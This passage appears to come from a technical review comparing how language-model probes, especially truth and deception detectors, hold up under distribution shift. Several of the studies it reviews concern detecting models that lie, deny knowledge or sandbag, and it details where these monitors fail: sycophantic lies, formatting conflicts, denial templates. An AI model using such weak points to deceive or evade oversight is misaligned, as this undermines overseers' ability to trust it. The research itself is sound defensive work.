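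The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, so size could have explained the difference in results. But larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues also trained the same language-model architecture on CivilComments to predict either the label from the text or the text from the label. Its lowest accuracy on any group was 35.7% when predicting the label and 61.4% when predicting the text. They argue that a discriminative network stops learning from most examples once it can classify them correctly using a misleading clue, while a generative network has to keep modelling the rest of the input.

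In a simplified version with artificial data, the generative method's advantage depended on how consistent the genuine clue was. When it was consistent, the generative method hardly used the misleading clue. When Li and colleagues made the genuine clue four times as variable, the discriminative method did better on both source and target.

These classifiers are also too slow for most uses at present, because they run a diffusion model repeatedly for every label. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch to keep the comparison fair, so their five wins don't show whether a generative classifier would beat a discriminative one fine-tuned from a large pretrained network. Fine-tuning from such a network added 5 to 23 points in the comparison by Naganuma and colleagues.

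## Which language-model representations and probes hold up under shift

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations. It does the same job as the linear head of an image network. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "deception direction". The training examples, the algorithm that turns them into weights, and the layer determine this direction and make up the probe's configuration. A study that compares algorithms still has to choose a training set and a layer.

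Transfer matters more for probes than for most classifiers, because people want to use them where they have no labels. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers can check a model's grocery lists but may be unable to check its ideas for AI safety research, so they train the reward model on grocery lists and hope that its scoring carries over to the research ideas. Lie detectors have the same problem. Researchers can train a probe on lies they instructed a model to tell, but they want it to catch unnoticed lies that the model tells on its own.

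### 1,440 truth probes and one winner

*How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* (2024) trained 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers. It tested each probe on every dataset, for a total of 25,920 evaluations. Training used 400 questions per probe, and testing used up to 2,000 others. The simplest algorithm, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones.

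The post measures transfer by "recovered accuracy". For each target dataset, the author trained probes with every algorithm and layer on the target's own training data, picked the best one on validation data and recorded its test accuracy. Then, for a probe trained elsewhere,

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best target-trained probe, capped at 100%.

This is a ratio to best whose reference is a probe with labelled target data. Because of the cap, beating the reference on one dataset can't offset a failure on another.

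To find the best probe, the author compared each pair of probes on the 16 or 17 datasets, out of 18, that neither had trained on, and chose the probe with the most pairwise wins. A fraction-of-best score would have been nearly useless because, without ties, the 18 datasets could have at most 18 winners, and at least 1,422 probes would have scored zero.

The winning probe used difference-in-means on layer 21 and was trained on a dataset about sorting encyclopedia entries into categories. It recovered 92.8% of the accuracy on average. The pairwise comparisons used validation examples and the reported results used separate test examples, which removes some of the luck. But both sets came from the same 18 datasets, so this is still oracle selection, and users should expect less than 92.8% on a new dataset. This is less of a concern because changing the algorithm, training set or layer one at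 a time gave probes that did nearly as well.

Probes from layer 9 and below transferred poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. Those later layers are seven of the ten, so at least a quarter of all 1,440 probes recovered more than 80%.

The algorithms differed little on average. The exception was linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for how activations vary together. It did better than plain difference in means on the source dataset but worse on other datasets. A commenter on the post had found the same in separate experiments. Someone who picked an algorithm by source accuracy could therefore have picked the one that transferred worst.

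Readers also asked whether the measure overrates weak probes, and one suggested that a random probe would get 100%. The author replied that a random probe would score poorly because all probes on a dataset are compared with the same reference, the accuracy of the best probe. The author had checked the reference accuracies and found them sensible, but had not published them.

The reply answers the reader's question, but a milder version of the worry remains, because guessing gets a higher fraction-of-best score when the best probe is weaker. On a yes-or-no dataset, guessing gives 50% accuracy. That is about 50% of the best target-trained probe's accuracy if that probe reaches 99.3%, as it did on one of the city datasets, but 80% if it reaches only 62.5%.

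*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on source data and tested it on two insider-trading tasks and on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They also trained probes on the target data. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their AUROC values. The final column subtracts 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing, from both scores before dividing.

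| Target | Transferred probe | Target-trained probe | Recovered | Recovered above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 | 93% | 86% |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 | 74% | 46% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 70% | 29% |

The sandbagging probe is only a little better than guessing, yet it "recovers" 70%.

### Counting wins among lie detectors

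*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) reports enough results to count how often each method wins. It tests lie detectors for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that the tested models produced themselves. The hardest dataset consists of hazardous questions whose answers the model knows but often denies knowing.

Two of the detectors in the table are ordinary probes trained the same way on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, but at different layers. The persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. The last detector adds the persona and knowledge scores. The last two columns are calculated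 from the AUROC values in the other columns.

| Detector | Convincing game | Hazardous choice | Denied knowledge | Insider trading | Instructed lies | Mean | Lowest | Fraction of best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction probe, layer 20 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.682 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Instruction probe, layer 40 | 0.972 | 0.675 | 0.936 | 0.338 | 0.971 | 0.778 | 0.338 | 0.2 |
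| Persona direction | 0.912 | 0.712 | 0.912 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.712 | 0.4 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.641 | 0.830 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.825 | 0.641 | 0.2 |
| Persona plus knowledge | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.909 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.820 | 0 |

Like method B in the invented table, the combined detector never comes first but has the highest mean and by far the highest minimum. The layer-20 probe comes first more often, but on denied knowledge it nearly always ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The means of the combined detector and the persona direction are too close to separate the two, so only the minimum clearly favours the combined detector.

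The layer can decide who leads the count. Al Zami and colleagues built persona directions from three sets of characters: those that earlier researchers had published, ten new ones that deny or admit knowledge, and both sets together. Counting wins over six datasets (the five above plus the instruction pairs) and splitting ties gives:

| Characters | Mean, layer 20 | Fraction of best, layer 20 | Mean, layer 40 | Fraction of best, layer 40 |
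| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 0.791 | 0.50 | 0.832 | 0.06 |
| New | 0.866 | 0.17 | 0.912 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.904 | 0.33 | 0.916 | 0.39 |

At layer 20, the published characters score highest on half the datasets but have the lowest mean, because their score of 0.148 on denied knowledge lowers it. At layer 40, they score highest on almost none. The combined set has the highest mean at both layers but does not lead in the number of datasets won at either layer.

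A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector either. On denied knowledge, moving the instruction probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raised its AUROC from 0.109 to 0.936. But at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the probe still caught none of the lies, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not where they fall relative to a threshold.

The layer-40 probe's win on that dataset is also less impressive than it looks, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and labeling every such denial a lie scores 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On those, the probe fell to 0.779 and the persona direction to 0.721, which is within the range of random directions. The knowledge direction scored 0.793 and the combined detector 0.787, though the training prompts for the knowledge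 direction copied the dataset's template.

### Choosing the examples and the layer

Training examples may matter even more than the layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each on the same facts under an honest and a dishonest instruction. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, but they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. The truth-probe post and Al Zami and colleagues tested a wider range of layers and found large differences between them, so the 2.7% probably reflects the three layers tried more than the effect of layer in general.

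Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much selecting among probes can improve results. The default wording had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Using each dataset's labels to pick its best probe, from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, gave an average of 0.797. Selection on the validation set thus achieved about 30% of the gain over the default wording that selection with each dataset's labels did, even though the validation examples came from three of the ten test datasets.

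The best specialised probe beat the default on each of the ten datasets, but the best of many candidates would usually beat a single default anyway. In a fairer test, the probe for each dataset was chosen in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated 16 datasets, one for each kind of deception, and the probe trained for that kind beat the default on 12 of them, a win rate of 0.75 with a Wilson interval of 0.51 to 0.90.

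Luck had a considerable effect on which probe scored best, even without any shift. When a dataset was split in half, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. Chance would give 6%, so the result on one half is informative, but a rerun would often change which probe is counted as the winner.

Source accuracy is little help in choosing a layer when it barely varies between layers. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were between 91.4% and 92.9% accurate on new examples of the same kind at all five layers tested, but their accuracy on instructed deception ranged from 82% to 98%. The layer with the highest source accuracy also tied for the highest target accuracy, but its lead on the source was less than a point, which is weak evidence for a choice that can change target accuracy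 by 16 points. There may be no layer that is best for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer and the best way to combine the activations of several words both differed between deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (April 2026) studies a quite different concept, the language level of learners' essays, and shows that the ranking of probe types does not hold under shift. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to grade the essays, using seven models, five kinds of probe, every fifth layer and nine essay collections in seven languages. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and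 0.379 on a collection left out of training. A baseline given only essay, sentence and word lengths scored 0.446 and 0.336, so most of the probes' advantage disappeared on the left-out collection.

On familiar collections, the middle layers were consistently the best. On left-out collections, the leading model and the leading kind of probe changed irregularly from one layer to the next. Counting each model as a setting, and taking each probe at its best layer, gives these results:

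| Probe | Fraction of best, same collections | Fraction of best, left-out collection | Mean kappa, left-out collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.429 |
| Ordinal regression | 0 | 0.14 | 0.451 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0.14 | 0.436 |
| Neural network, predicting a number | 0 | 0.14 | 0.431 |
| Neural network, predicting a class | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.431 |

The network that predicts a class won for six of the seven models on familiar essays, but for only one on essays from left-out collections. On the left-out collections, linear regression had the most wins but the lowest mean, while ordinal regression, which treats the levels as ordered but not evenly spaced, had the highest mean and one win. The ranking by wins also changes if each probe is scored by its average over all layers instead of its best layer, with the class-predicting network winning for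 four of the seven models on these collections. The average is closer to what a user could expect, because picking the best layer for a left-out collection requires its grades.

### More elaborate probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse under distribution shift than logistic regression on the model's plain activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, so one might expect probes built on them to depend less on accidents of the training data. The comparison used eight shifted datasets. The researchers translated three, changed the names or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters in three more, and used deliberately extreme versions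 of two language tests.

They compared one autoencoder probe with one baseline, and chose that autoencoder because descriptions of its features were available. A different autoencoder might have transferred better. They also examined three datasets more closely. On two of them, keeping only the feature that another language model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052.

For data without a shift, Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods improved test results, rather than counting wins. They used validation data to select a method for each dataset, first from the five alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. This procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of 113 datasets, but the average test result fell slightly, so some of those 14 wins were evidently luck. They dropped this comparison for the shifted datasets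 because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

Clymer and colleagues had reached a similar result with reward models in 2023. They compared seven ways of adapting LLaMA-30B on 69 shifts, such as from Python problems to US history questions, and no method was consistently the best. Their measure, "elicitation", also divides a model's accuracy by that of models trained on the target data, and they subtracted the unadapted model's accuracy to get the gain. On the 15 hardest shifts, a difference-in-means method gained 12% out of a possible 48%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, gained 4%, although it was more accurate when both were trained on target data (94% against 86%).

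That lead is partly due to the choice of settings. Clymer and colleagues picked the 15 settings partly because standard fine-tuning, in this case LoRA, did badly on them. On the broad set of extreme shifts, such as from easy to hard problems, difference in means and LoRA both gained 7%. Difference in means still led, 14% to 9%, on shifts designed to expose particular mistakes, such as preferring a disobedient answer when the prompt offers $100 for disobeying.

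### A hundred seeds for each architecture

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of probe architectures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which studies probes that detect cyber-attack requests sent to Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations and tested them on nine datasets, including very long prompts and disguised attacks. They measured false alarms on the four datasets of harmless requests and misses on the five datasets of attacks.

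Counting wins over these nine sets is misleading. Among 16 classifiers, including three prompted language models, the one with the most first places was a probe that looks for the highest-scoring word anywhere in the prompt. It was best or tied on four sets, but it raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. A detector that flagged every request as an attack would be best or tied on all five attack sets. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the probe with the most first places was second from last, at 21.9%. The classifier with the lowest weighted error, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.0%, came first on none of the nine sets, and neither did the probe they selected for further work.

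Each architecture was trained with 100 random seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, rather than the median seed, lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across architectures and by 0.003 for the median architecture. The gap between the best architecture and a simple linear probe, both at their median seeds, was 0.039. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen one, so choosing by validation loss missed much of the possible gain.

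To test whether one architecture was really better than another, Kramár and colleagues resampled the seeds, applied the same selection within each resample, and counted how often one architecture's chosen probe had a lower test loss than the other's. The selected architecture averages scores over short windows of text and takes the highest average. It beat an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons. It won 51% of comparisons against an architecture found by automated search and 48% against a close variant, so they concluded that these three architectures were equally good as far as they could tell.

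This method suits anyone who will train many seeds and keep one, because it tests that whole procedure. But it resamples only the seeds and keeps the nine test sets and their weights fixed, so a frequency above 99.6% doesn't measure how likely the architecture is to win on a new kind of data.

### When the representation fails, and when only the probe does

A probe can transfer poorly because the activations no longer separate true from false, or because they do but the probe uses the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars found that probes trained on the target data did well on all three tasks, so the activations still contained the information. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (such as definitions, logic or ethics) transferred well to the other four, but were close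 to guessing on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

Ying and colleagues chose the layer and algorithm by transfer among the five truth types, which may make those results look slightly better than they are but can't explain the failure on sycophancy. They also explained almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing the directions of the source and target probes, giving more weight to directions in which the target activations vary more. Users can't rely on this comparison for selection, because training the target probe requires labelled target data.

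Training on several kinds of lie at once looks like the most dependable improvement so far. When Al Zami and colleagues set denied knowledge aside, a probe trained on all the other datasets scored 0.915, about the same as their persona direction at 0.917. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained deception probes on 28 families of data, and the probes were still improving at 153,000 examples.

Better training data may not be enough to make a probe hold up under some shifts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote statements with typos, in unusual word order or in another language, then trained new probes on the rewritten statements. Even these probes were worse at separating true statements from false ones when the statements were less like ordinary text. This happened in all ten models they tested, so the weakness seems to lie in the representations.

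A probe may also transfer well because it detects some property other than truth that carries over to the new data. The 2024 post tested whether its probes merely detected likely-sounding text, and concluded that 94.6% of those recovering over 80% measured something more. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) set three harder tests for eight published probes that differ mainly in their training data. In the first, the false answer was the more likely one. In the second, a character privately held the false belief. In the third, the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "[11]" or "(13)". Every probe failed at least one test. von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe that passed all three, but its training data included true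 and false answers that conflict with instructions, so the third test is a weaker check on that probe than on the others.
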